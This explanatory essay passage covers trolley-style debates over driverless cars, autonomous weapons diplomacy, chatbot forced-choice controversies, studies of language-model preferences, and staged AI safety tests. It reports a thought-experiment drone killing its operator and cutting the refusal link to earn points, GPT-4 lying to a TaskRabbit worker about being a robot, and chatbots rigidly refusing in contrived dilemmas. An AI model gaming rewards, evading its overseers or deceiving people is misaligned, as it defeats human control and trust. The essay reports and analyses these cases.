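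Some critics reject the fleet-level trade as well. At a TechCrunch event in 2025, an interviewer asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether society would accept a death involving one of its cars. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) took her answer as a sign that she was ready to pull the lever, and asked why anyone would do so instead of creating a future where nobody dies. The novelist Dorothy Allison had similarly responded to a puzzle about whom to save with one lifeboat by asking why there weren't more. Waiting behind the cyclist is one way to avoid such a choice, but as Himmelreich noted, any car that goes faster than walking pace may hit a child who runs out at the last second.

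A claim by David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, has the same problem. He called the dilemma a myth, arguing that a driverless car could not in theory end up unable to prevent an accident. The French motoring site Caradisiac reported his claim on 21 August 2026 in *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, and expressed doubt about it by adding "Vraiment ?" (really?).

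Contrary to Twohig, even a car that reacts instantly cannot always stop in time, so there are still crashes to distribute and the statistical version remains. If a child steps out from behind a parked van 5 metres ahead, such a car, braking at 7 metres per second squared, can stop in time only if it is travelling below about 19 miles per hour. It could pass every parked van at that speed, but whether it should is another choice about how much of other people's safety to trade for its passengers' time. In San Francisco in 2023, another driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and investigators doubted that the car could have avoided her.

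At least one manufacturer has planned for trolley-like cases. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) cites a review of manufacturers' safety reports that found no mention of trolley problems, though several companies discussed rare and difficult "edge cases". Nuro, which makes delivery vehicles that carry no people, wrote that in an "unavoidable collision scenario" its vehicle could put the safety of humans ahead of its contents. Choosing people over cargo is easy, but it is still a decision made in advance about who or what should come to harm.

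A weaker version of Twohig's claim, that a car will hardly ever identify two people and pick one to kill, is much more plausible. No major crash investigation has since contradicted the engineers who said this in 2015 and 2016. This claim has no bearing on the cyclists and passengers in the table, because nobody singles them out either.

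## 2012 to 2026: Killer-robot scenarios, the UN talks and the weapons already in service

Driverless cars hardly ever pick out a person to harm, but autonomous weapons are designed to select and attack targets without further human action once activated. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic called for a ban on such weapons in *Losing Humanity*, and illustrated the danger with an invented scene. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. A human soldier could recognise a game and a worried parent, but a machine might register only two armed people and a third running towards it.

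Human Rights Watch's hypothetical scene isn't a dilemma, because the right action is obvious and the machine misperceives what is in front of it, which is an ordinary engineering failure. Human Rights Watch also described automatic defences already in use, such as Israel's Iron Dome, as forerunners of fully autonomous weapons, which it thought might be 20 to 30 years away.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, began work in April 2013. That November, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and they first met to do so in May 2014. According to Russell (2022), a Berkeley computer scientist who advised the campaigners, fear of machines accidentally targeting civilians was one of the main reasons for that meeting.

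Russell came to regard this focus as a strategic mistake. American and British delegates could answer that better target recognition would protect civilians, and that answer would get stronger as the technology improved. He also thought the argument about accuracy diverted attention from a much larger danger. Critics of hypothetical dilemmas usually make the opposite complaint, that imagined catastrophes distract people from ordinary failures.

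In 2015 he described that catastrophe to the CCW. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive, and a shipping container could hold a million of them. Piloted drones require roughly one pilot each, but autonomous drones require none, so anyone who could buy a million of them could also launch them all.

### Slaughterbots

Russell decided to make a film after a senior Pentagon official assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the software villain of the *Terminator* films. Russell told Crowder (2017) in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that he had never been worried about that. He wrote a one-page outline, which the production company Space Digital turned into a very different script. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risk, paid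 for the production.

*Slaughterbots* lasts just under eight minutes. The head of a fictional arms company shows an audience a palm-sized drone with face recognition and an explosive charge. The drone flies at a dummy and blows open its skull. He boasts that nobody can stop these drones and that $25 million worth could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use them to murder members of Congress and student activists. At the end, Russell tells viewers that the film only combines and miniaturises technologies that already exist.

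The campaign hosted the premiere of *Slaughterbots* in Geneva in November 2017, during the UN talks, according to shortfil.ms (2017). Many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the sales pitch in the film was real. The Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell, "Why are we discussing science fiction?" and said that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Human Rights Watch had given nearly the same estimate five years earlier, whereas Russell's colleagues in robotics had estimated 18 months at most. The film had more than 2 million views within six weeks, and news outlets began to illustrate the subject with stills from it instead of pictures of the Terminator.

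### The argument about the film

Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, thought the film was excellent propaganda but a terrible argument. He published his critique, *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), in IEEE Spectrum and through his think tank, the Center for a New American Security. He accepted that the technology existed but disputed four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes: that governments would mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that governments could not keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. Russell replied in IEEE Spectrum in January 2018, with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute.

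Scharre wrote that the US government was already working on ways to jam, shoot down and ensnare small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Russell had told Crowder a few weeks earlier that he knew of no effective countermeasure. The Navy had a laser, but it could attack only one fairly large drone at a time. Lawfare published a further objection, that an autonomous drone has no radio link to an operator that could be jammed.

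The war in Ukraine has since provided evidence for both men. Choussat (2026) reports that only a small share of drones get past the jamming, guns, interceptors and nets, yet drones cause 80% of the casualties. Schneier's *The Future of Drone Warfare* quotes a Ukrainian drone instructor who said that his academy's $400 attack drones were almost impossible to shoot down and that "only a net can help". So Scharre was right about the chicken wire, but a defender needs it everywhere a drone might attack. Most of these drones have had human pilots, so the war is only a partial test of defences against autonomous ones.

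Scharre and Russell disagreed less about terrorists than they appeared to. Scharre thought nothing could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude weapons. Russell thought that a group with a few dozen drones might as well pilot them, and that autonomy mattered only with tens of thousands. Both views imply that an attack on the film's scale would need something like a national arms industry. They differed on whether governments would build such drones and then lose control of them. In their January reply, Russell and his colleagues wrote that they and many other experts still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could cause mass destruction. Scharre answered them the following month in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018). He pointed to 13 homemade drones that had just attacked a Russian air base in Syria, and predicted larger and more autonomous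 attacks, though not mass destruction.

Lee, an ethicist at the University of Portsmouth, asked why anyone would go to the expense, since killers in Rwanda had murdered 850,000 people in three months in 1994, mainly with machetes and garden tools. But that genocide required many people willing to kill, and Russell feared that autonomous weapons would make them unnecessary.

Scharre also argued that a ban would not stop terrorists from making their own weapons. It might not even cover the drones in the film, which choose their victims quite precisely. Russell and his colleagues called his pessimism inconsistent with the historical record. Russell had told Crowder that chemical weapons are easy to make, but that the treaty against them keeps large quantities off the market, partly because chemical companies must check their customers' identities. This is a good answer to Scharre if the danger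 depends on quantity, but inspectors would have a harder job with drones because a piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software.

### What surveys found about killer robots and public opinion

Both camps assumed that fiction was shaping public opinion. Scharre wrote in his book *Army of None* that he was "continually struck by how much the Terminator films influence debate" (quoted by ICDS, an Estonian think tank, in 2018). Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, surveyed 1,000 Americans around the time the campaign began. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that 55% opposed autonomous weapons and 53% supported the campaign for a ban. The survey took place years before *Slaughterbots* was released, so the film cannot have caused that opposition.

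Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then ran an experiment, published in 2018, which they summarised for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that they would have the films in mind, and half afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" changed people's answers. Neither the phrase nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

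The exception was people who had seen a lot of science fiction. They were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they had just answered questions about films. Young and Carpenter did not assign how much science fiction people had seen, so these people may have differed from the rest in other ways. The experiment could also have missed a small effect. With 500 people in each half and opinion at around 55%, chance alone can produce a gap of about six percentage points. The experiment also did not show anyone a film, so it did not test the effect of *Slaughterbots*.

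The label "killer robots" may have had more influence on journalists. Carpenter observed that it seemed to affect coverage of the campaign. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, she attributed most of the science-fiction framing to the media and independent bloggers, not the campaign groups.

Later experiments suggest that people care most about whether the weapons work. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reported that support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary. In *Algorithmic Aversion* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka asked 999 Americans to imagine a commander choosing between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one in a UN-mandated operation against insurgents. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, which differed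 in each drone's risk of hitting the wrong target and in who would be responsible for civilian deaths. Most people started out averse to the autonomous drone, but support for it rose quickly when its risk of error was even slightly lower than the other drone's. Telling participants that a commander would be accountable made no detectable difference.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka later worked with Anja Dahlmann on a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded to risk in much the same way, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, and it did not matter whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. A lurid image had evidently not stopped these participants from using error rates when they were given them.

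### The Patriot shootings

Militaries already had some experience of those errors. On 23 March 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In both cases the Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile.

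The British inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, found several causes for the loss of the Tornado:

- The Patriot's software recognised anti-radar missiles by criteria broad enough to cover models from all over the world, and a jet descending towards its base met them.
- The Tornado did not answer the electronic signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself, probably because its equipment had lost power.
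- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of what else was in the air.
- The crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and not on spotting false alarms.

The crew had about a minute to decide. According to the inquiry, if they had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

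The Defense Science Board, an American panel, reported in 2005 that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That made sense against a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles while the coalition flew 41,000 sorties. With about 60 Patriot units in the region, there were millions of occasions on which one might mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. With 2 million such occasions, an error rate of one in a million would produce two shootings.

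John Hawley, an Army psychologist who spent years studying the Patriot, blamed both uncritical trust in automation and training that relied too much on routine drills. He quoted a general's description of the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by 1 minute of panic". Uber's operator in Tempe had much the same job, although the Patriot crews had to make a decision and did so based on bad information.

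Proposals to ban autonomous weapons often exclude missile defence systems. Russell, for example, excludes them because "their targets are missiles and not humans". That is true of their intended targets, but the men in the Tornado and the F/A-18 died because a missile defence system misidentified their aircraft as missiles.

### Norms set by air defence

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts examined the consequences of this gap. They studied 28 air-defence systems with automated features, some of which had been in service for decades, and accidents involving such systems. Many governments at the UN talks said humans must keep "meaningful" control over weapons. Bode and Watts argued that militaries had meanwhile been setting a much weaker standard through everyday practice, without public debate.

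In their account, an operator who exercises real control must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the surrounding situation, and have the time and ability to question the system's recommendations. As designers automate more of the work, the operator has less to do and gets less practice, but still has to catch the rare mistake within seconds. An official can truthfully say that a human approved the attack, even if that person had no realistic chance of recognising the error.

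One of their cases is Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the US warship *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members told the captain it was descending towards them. The Navy's investigation suggested that the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit a scenario they already had in mind.

The Patriot failures meet one condition for displacement, since two official inquiries had described them publicly years before the campaign began. The UN talks also had a mandate limited to "emerging technologies" and met for only a week or two a year, so they had little time for weapons already in service. But the killer-robot scenarios were probably not the main reason for that mandate, because many of the governments taking part owned air-defence systems and did not want to restrict them. The campaigners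 also had a tactical reason to concentrate on new weapons, which are easier to ban before armies depend on them.

### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulation in which an AI controlled a drone. Its task was to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human operator had the final say over each attack. The AI earned points for destroying sites, so when the operator refused permission, it killed the operator. When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to send refusals.

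The society included the story in its summary of the conference, and in early June news outlets around the world reported that an AI drone had killed its operator in an Air Force test. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to, because the outcome was plausible.

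The scenario's logic is sound, given its assumptions. Suppose there are ten sites, each worth 10 points, and the operator refuses permission for four. A drone that obeys earns 60 points, and one that first kills the operator earns 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator reduces that to 50, so obeying is better. But a drone that destroys the tower instead incurs no penalty and still earns 100. Researchers have seen real AI systems exploit badly chosen rewards in similar ways.

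The story depends on a strange safety design, in which the drone may fire unless somebody tells it not to. If the drone could not fire without a signal from the operator, it would gain nothing by killing the operator or cutting the link. Whether or not the scenario happened, it is useful if it leads a designer to check for this flaw.

Hamilton had also worked on a real system that takes control from pilots who lose consciousness or become disoriented, to stop their F-16s from flying into the ground. He told the same conference that pilots had resisted it. The system has saved lives and raises practical questions about trust in automation, but the imaginary drone made the headlines. The coverage did not obviously displace anything, since an F-16 safety system was unlikely to make the front page that week.

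### What the scenarios did to the talks

The early scenarios probably helped start the talks. The CCW decided to take up the subject seven months after the campaign's launch, which is fast for disarmament diplomacy. *Slaughterbots* could not have contributed to this, because it appeared three and a half years after the first meeting and nearly a year after governments had agreed to set up a formal expert group.

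It is harder to show that the scenarios slowed the talks. The Russian ambassador's outburst suggests that they gave opponents an easy retort, and the campaigners' own estimate of 20 to 30 years made it easier still. That retort soon weakened. A 2021 UN report stated that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had "hunted down" retreating fighters in Libya the year before, although it did not establish that the drones had killed anyone while operating autonomously. Also in 2021, the Future of Life Institute cited battlefield use when it released a sequel to the film (Jones, *Special Newsletter*, 2021). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots was using weapons deployed in Ukraine to argue its case (*Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, 2026). If talk of science fiction had been the real obstacle, this evidence should have changed opponents' minds, but the major military powers still refused to accept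 binding rules.

The CCW's procedure explains much more of the delay, because it requires consensus, which lets a single country block an agreement. In November 2024, Russia held up the annual meeting for much of a day by refusing to adopt the rules of procedure, according to Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024).

The scenarios influenced what kind of rule people asked for. Somebody worried about the children with toy guns will want a human to check each target, while somebody worried about the swarm may prefer a minimum size for autonomous weapons. In late 2019, Russell and other experts met at Tegmark's house and considered banning only autonomous weapons below a certain weight and explosive payload. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams, was a precedent. Such a rule would prevent the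 massacre in the film but allow autonomous tanks, submarines and fighter aircraft. It would also do nothing about a Patriot battery with an undertrained crew, which needs better identification equipment, displays and training.

The experts finished three years of work early on 5 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on a definition of the weapons. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that governments had significantly watered down the final report, but noted that a record number now supported negotiating binding rules.

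On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draw up a text, but left open whether it would be legally binding. Around 100 countries wanted a binding text, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", while Tegmark complained that governments were content to keep talking as the weapons enabled atrocities. A rule for weapons that select and attack targets without further human action could apply to a Patriot in its automatic mode, unless the drafters exempt air defence.

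## 2023 to 2026: Forced-choice questions to chatbots reach federal procurement rules

On 5 February 2023, Aaron Sibarium, a reporter at the conservative Washington Free Beacon, posted a screenshot of a conversation with ChatGPT (Villarreal, 2023, *Elon Musk finds it 'concerning'*). OpenAI had released the chatbot two months earlier. It runs on a language model, an AI system trained to predict text. Sibarium had asked whether it would be right to say a racial slur if that would stop an atomic bomb from going off, and ChatGPT replied that saying one was never acceptable.

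Goforth's *People are mad ChatGPT isn't falling for their absurd hypotheticals* lists conditions as strict as any of Thomson's: the speaker is alone, nobody will hear the slur, nothing else will disarm the bomb, and there is no way to evacuate the area or call the authorities. Two versions of ChatGPT's answer circulated. Both called the decision difficult and concluded that the harm of racist language outweighed saving millions of lives. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, replied "Concerning" after the science presenter Liv Boeree tweeted that the exchange summed up people's worries about "woke institutional capture".

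Eleven days after Sibarium's post, OpenAI promised to fix ChatGPT's "glaring and subtle biases", as Bass (2023) reported in *Buzzy ChatGPT chatbot is so error-prone*. The chatbot had drawn many other complaints by then, so the slur prompt was at most one of the reasons for the promise.

### Gemini and Caitlyn Jenner

A year later, users asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, a similar question. They asked whether someone should misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a prominent transgender woman, if that would stop a nuclear apocalypse. Pinkvilla's *Elon Musk Attacks Google Over Gemini AI's Response On Misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* quotes an answer that began with "No" and then called the question "a complex one" with "no easy answer". In another version, on Nordot, misgendering was the only way to prevent the apocalypse, and Gemini replied that it would "never" be acceptable.

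Musk again spread the story, calling the answer "extremely alarming" and saying a senior Google executive had told him it would take a few months to fix. But Musk's own chatbot, Grok, which he had promoted as an anti-woke alternative, gave one user almost the same answer, according to Thalen's *Elon Musk freaks over Google AI's 'woke' refusal to misgender Caitlyn Jenner*.

Google was already facing criticism because Gemini had generated pictures of Vikings, popes and Nazis as women or people of colour. Google said it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not accounted for cases where that made no sense, and that the model had also become much more cautious than intended. On 27 February 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some text and image responses had "shown bias" and promised better testing and launch procedures. His memo, which Semafor printed in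 full in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (2024), does not mention Jenner.

In June 2024, the Republican senators Cynthia Lummis, Mike Lee and J.D. Vance wrote to Pichai asking him to explain these failures (U.S. Senate letter, 2024). They cited Gemini's refusal to answer a different forced-choice question, whether Musk's memes or Hitler's atrocities had done more harm. Vance was vice president by the time the Jenner question reached federal policy.

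### Executive Order 14319

President Donald Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. It gives three examples of ideology corrupting AI. In the first two, one image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures, and another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people. In the third, a model told a user not to misgender anyone "even if necessary to stop a nuclear apocalypse". The order does not name Gemini or mention that the chatbot had called the question complex.

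Musk changed the question more when he retold the story to the podcaster Joe Rogan. In his version, reported by SPORTbible, ChatGPT and Gemini had rated misgendering Jenner as worse than a nuclear war that kills everyone. He added that a powerful AI with such values might eliminate humanity so that nobody could be misgendered. But someone can believe that an act is always forbidden without believing that it is worse than any disaster. Foot's judge, for example, may refuse to frame an innocent man without thinking that one death is worse than five.

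The order applies only to what federal agencies buy. They may procure only language models developed under two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

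The order probably would have been issued without the dilemma, since the pictures came first and had caused Google more trouble. The dilemma also does not clearly fit what the order prohibits. The truth-seeking principle covers questions of fact and analysis, and whether to misgender someone to prevent a war is a moral question. The neutrality principle fits better, but it prohibits developers only from introducing bias intentionally. The reporter Reed Albergotti argued in Semafor that Gemini's strange answers were unintended and resulted from technical errors Google made while trying to reduce bias.

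### What vendors have to provide

The budget office had 120 days to turn the order into instructions and took three weeks longer. Its director's memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), told agencies to request four things from language model vendors: an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies may also ask for other information, including the instructions the model receives before each conversation and the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor pays the cost of removing the model.

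Vought's memo never mentions the nuclear dilemma, and it quotes the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. By May the Department of Energy (2026) had issued instructions for its own contracts.

Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government. They objected partly because of the clause's "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The version that took effect on 19 October mostly drops that phrase, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition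 policy for new contracts*). They must also tell the government within seven days of any material change that makes a model more biased, less safe or less truthful. The government can test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time. GSA has not yet begun formal rulemaking on the clause.

The Pentagon kept closer to the original language. In a memo of 20 October, it told its buyers that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory and gave them model contract terms for enforcing the principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes these templates, which buyers can adapt to the risks of each purchase. Vought's requirements exempt national security systems, though he encouraged agencies to apply them there where practicable. His memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

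### Wrong answers in government

Governments had meanwhile encountered ordinary chatbot mistakes. In March 2024 the technology news site The Markup reported that New York City's official chatbot for businesses had told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and landlords they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal there. In May 2025 the news site NOTUS found that a federal report on children's health cited nonexistent studies, and other reporters found traces of OpenAI's software in its references. In July, the month of the order, staff at the Food and Drug Administration told CNN that the agency's new chatbot, Elsa, had invented studies.

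These failures were public before the budget office wrote its guidance, so they meet one condition for displacement. But the order's first principle is about truthfulness, which an invented study violates, and Vought also required agencies to let their own staff report such violations. The weakness is that none of the four items agencies must collect would show how often a model gets an agency's own questions wrong, though a vendor's summary may include general test scores. New York's chatbot could have come with all four and still given illegal advice about tips. There is no sign that the nuclear question caused this gap. A more likely cause is the order's instruction to the budget office to avoid "over-prescription" and give vendors latitude.

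### The case for extreme questions, and the reply

People who thought the chatbots' answers mattered had a reasonable argument. The commentator Ben Shapiro wrote that it was obviously bad to put avoiding a slur ahead of saving millions of people. An extreme question can be a useful test because the right answer is clear. A developer can defend a chatbot's refusal to repeat a slur in a history lesson as caution, but nobody can easily defend letting a city burn. Goodall's example of the two motorcyclists exposed a flaw in a crash rule in a similar way. Google's explanation of its pictures also supports the suspicion that training had taught the models some rules without sensible exceptions.

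Vice's *Conservatives Are Obsessed With Getting ChatGPT to Say the N-Word* replied that no computer will ever be in a position to stop a nuclear war by saying a slur. It argued that the outrage obscured real harms, such as police facial recognition that put innocent Black people in jail. But the article itself used the nuclear dilemma to bring up facial recognition, and it gave no evidence that anyone had stopped writing about facial recognition to write about the dilemma.

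Grok's answer is a better argument for the critics. If a chatbot that its owner promoted as anti-woke responds in nearly the same way as Google's, the cause may be something common to both companies' training. In that case, the answer is weak evidence of anyone's political intentions, though it could still be evidence of bias.

### What one answer leaves out

A screenshot can also mislead because chatbots' answers are usually partly random. If a model gives an absurd answer 2% of the time and 200 people ask it the question, the chance that at least one of them gets the absurd answer is about 98% (1 − 0.98^200), and a screenshot of that answer is the one that spreads. This probably doesn't explain the slur answer, because the Daily Dot tried the question and got a similar reply.

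The reply may still reveal little about what the model would do in other situations. Companies train chatbots to refuse requests for slurs, and in nearly all the requests they train on, refusing presumably harms no one. A model can learn from this to condemn slurs however many lives the questioner says are at stake. Companies also give a chatbot hidden instructions before the user's first message, so the same model may answer differently in another product. Even the two versions of the Jenner question, which differed only slightly, produced one answer expressing some doubt and one containing the word "never".

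Small changes in wording also affect models' answers in more careful tests. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that swapping one instruction for another that seemed to mean the same thing could change a model's choices, often for no obvious reason. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), seven models gave different advice depending on whether the prompt described the same odds as gains or losses. In the models tested repeatedly, the change in wording had more effect than running the same prompt again.

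### Exchange rates between lives

A study can remove much of this noise by asking many questions many times. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested 23 language models on 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10% fall in global poverty. Each forced-choice prompt offered two outcomes and allowed only the answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually ran each prompt ten times and presented every pair in both orders.

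The researchers then gave each outcome an average utility, a score for how much the model seems to value it, and a variance for how much that score fluctuates. The predicted probability of choosing one outcome over another depends on the difference between their averages, divided by the square root of the sum of their variances. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model has about an 84% chance of choosing the first outcome. These scores predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of sampled triples.

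The most striking results were exchange rates between lives. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives saved, and calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the rate appeared to be about ten American lives to one Japanese life. Under the logarithmic assumption, a modest difference in utility becomes a large ratio. If utility equals the natural logarithm of the number saved plus a constant for each country, a gap of 2.3 between two countries' constants produces a rate of ten to one.

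Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this ranking arose from the lack of a neutral answer. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose "No preference" every time on a five-point scale. The Moral Machine had similarly recorded which victims people chose when they might have preferred not to choose.

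This doesn't prove that GPT-4o is impartial. Training may have taught it to say that all lives are equal, and a forced choice might reveal a bias that this answer hides. But a model with no preference also has to pick something, so a small, meaningless tendency could look like a moral ranking.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o expressed indifference by always picking the same letter. When choosing between a car and $3,000, it always picked "A", whichever option came first, but it consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, but studies that use only one order can mistake them for a preference. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on different mixtures of opinions and measured how far they agreed with various statements. In most cases, reversing the order of the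 options also reversed the apparent effect of the training.

### Whether the preferences carry over

Mazeika and colleagues found that their scores barely changed when they translated the prompts, added typing errors or put them after pages of unrelated software code. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested contexts closer to everyday use by having five models make the same kinds of choices while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. Over 1.2 million choices, the models ranked broad categories of outcome in roughly the same order, but the exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would change a rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life to about four or about 25. In a separate test of country preferences, the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the most sensitive to context.

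Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether a model's preferences hold when the preferred option improves. A model that prefers a 10% fall in poverty to some alternative should also prefer a 20% fall to it. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared them with 30 fixed alternatives. GPT-5.4 chose better versions at least as often as worse ones across the whole scale in only 41.3% of these comparisons. The figure rose to 58.6% when the model could reason before answering. The test is severe because it counts any drop in how often the model chose an outcome as a failure, however small, but models would have to pass it for anyone to predict their choices in new cases with much confidence.

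Forced choices can still produce a very consistent ranking. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to some of the choices made by seven newer models correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of their remaining choices. But the paper describes a "utility-behavior gap", because a preference a model expresses in forced choices may not work as an incentive when the model has a task to do.

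The tests that GSA's clause allows could have the same problem. If officials ask a chatbot to choose between political statements, they may learn little about how it will handle a letter from a member of the public. They could instead take several thousand such letters, change only the writer's politics, race or sex, and compare the replies. The replies would also show how often the chatbot gets the law wrong.

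## 2023 to 2026: Staged scenarios in language-model safety tests

Testers use staged scenarios to see how a language model acts when it has a job and the tools to do it, whereas a forced-choice prompt records only which option it picks. The scenarios are fictional situations in which the model reads messages, makes plans and takes actions. Most are designed to bring out behaviour that would be rare in ordinary use. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 sessions, a tester who watches 1,000 ordinary sessions has less than a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999^1000), but a product that handles a million sessions a day will do it about 100 times a day. So testers create conditions that they think will provoke it. Like car crash tests, these scenarios try to produce a rare event on purpose, so they don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

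### The hired worker

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), to test whether the model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's report on the model's testing, called the model "ineffective" at this and described one exchange from the tests. The model had messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs, and asked them to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out software). The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, then replied that it had a vision impairment.

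The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later published a fuller account, *The TaskRabbit example*, in which the model appears to take less initiative. ARC instructed it to hire a human and gave it a TaskRabbit account, a debit card and a false name, Mary Brown. It had no browser, so a researcher carried out its clicks and typed back what the pages showed. When it got stuck at a CAPTCHA and planned to hand the problem to a copy of itself, the researcher replaced that plan with a hint to go back to the worker. The model does seem to have come up with the lie itself. The published transcript contains no instruction to claim a disability, although ARC withheld the exact wording of some prompts. The test ended without success because the CAPTCHA had expired by the time the model entered the worker's answer.

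Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be 'Vision-Impaired' Human* appeared within days of the system card. Its headline has the events in the wrong order. The model hired the worker with an ordinary offer of $20, and the worker had already set up an account for it and solved one CAPTCHA before asking about robots. But Vice had only OpenAI's brief summary to work from, and it reported that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself. The test is also listed in a public catalogue of AI failures, the AI Incident Database, as *Report 2839*. The listing is defensible because the worker was a real person and the model did deceive him.

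### Blackmail at Summit Bridge

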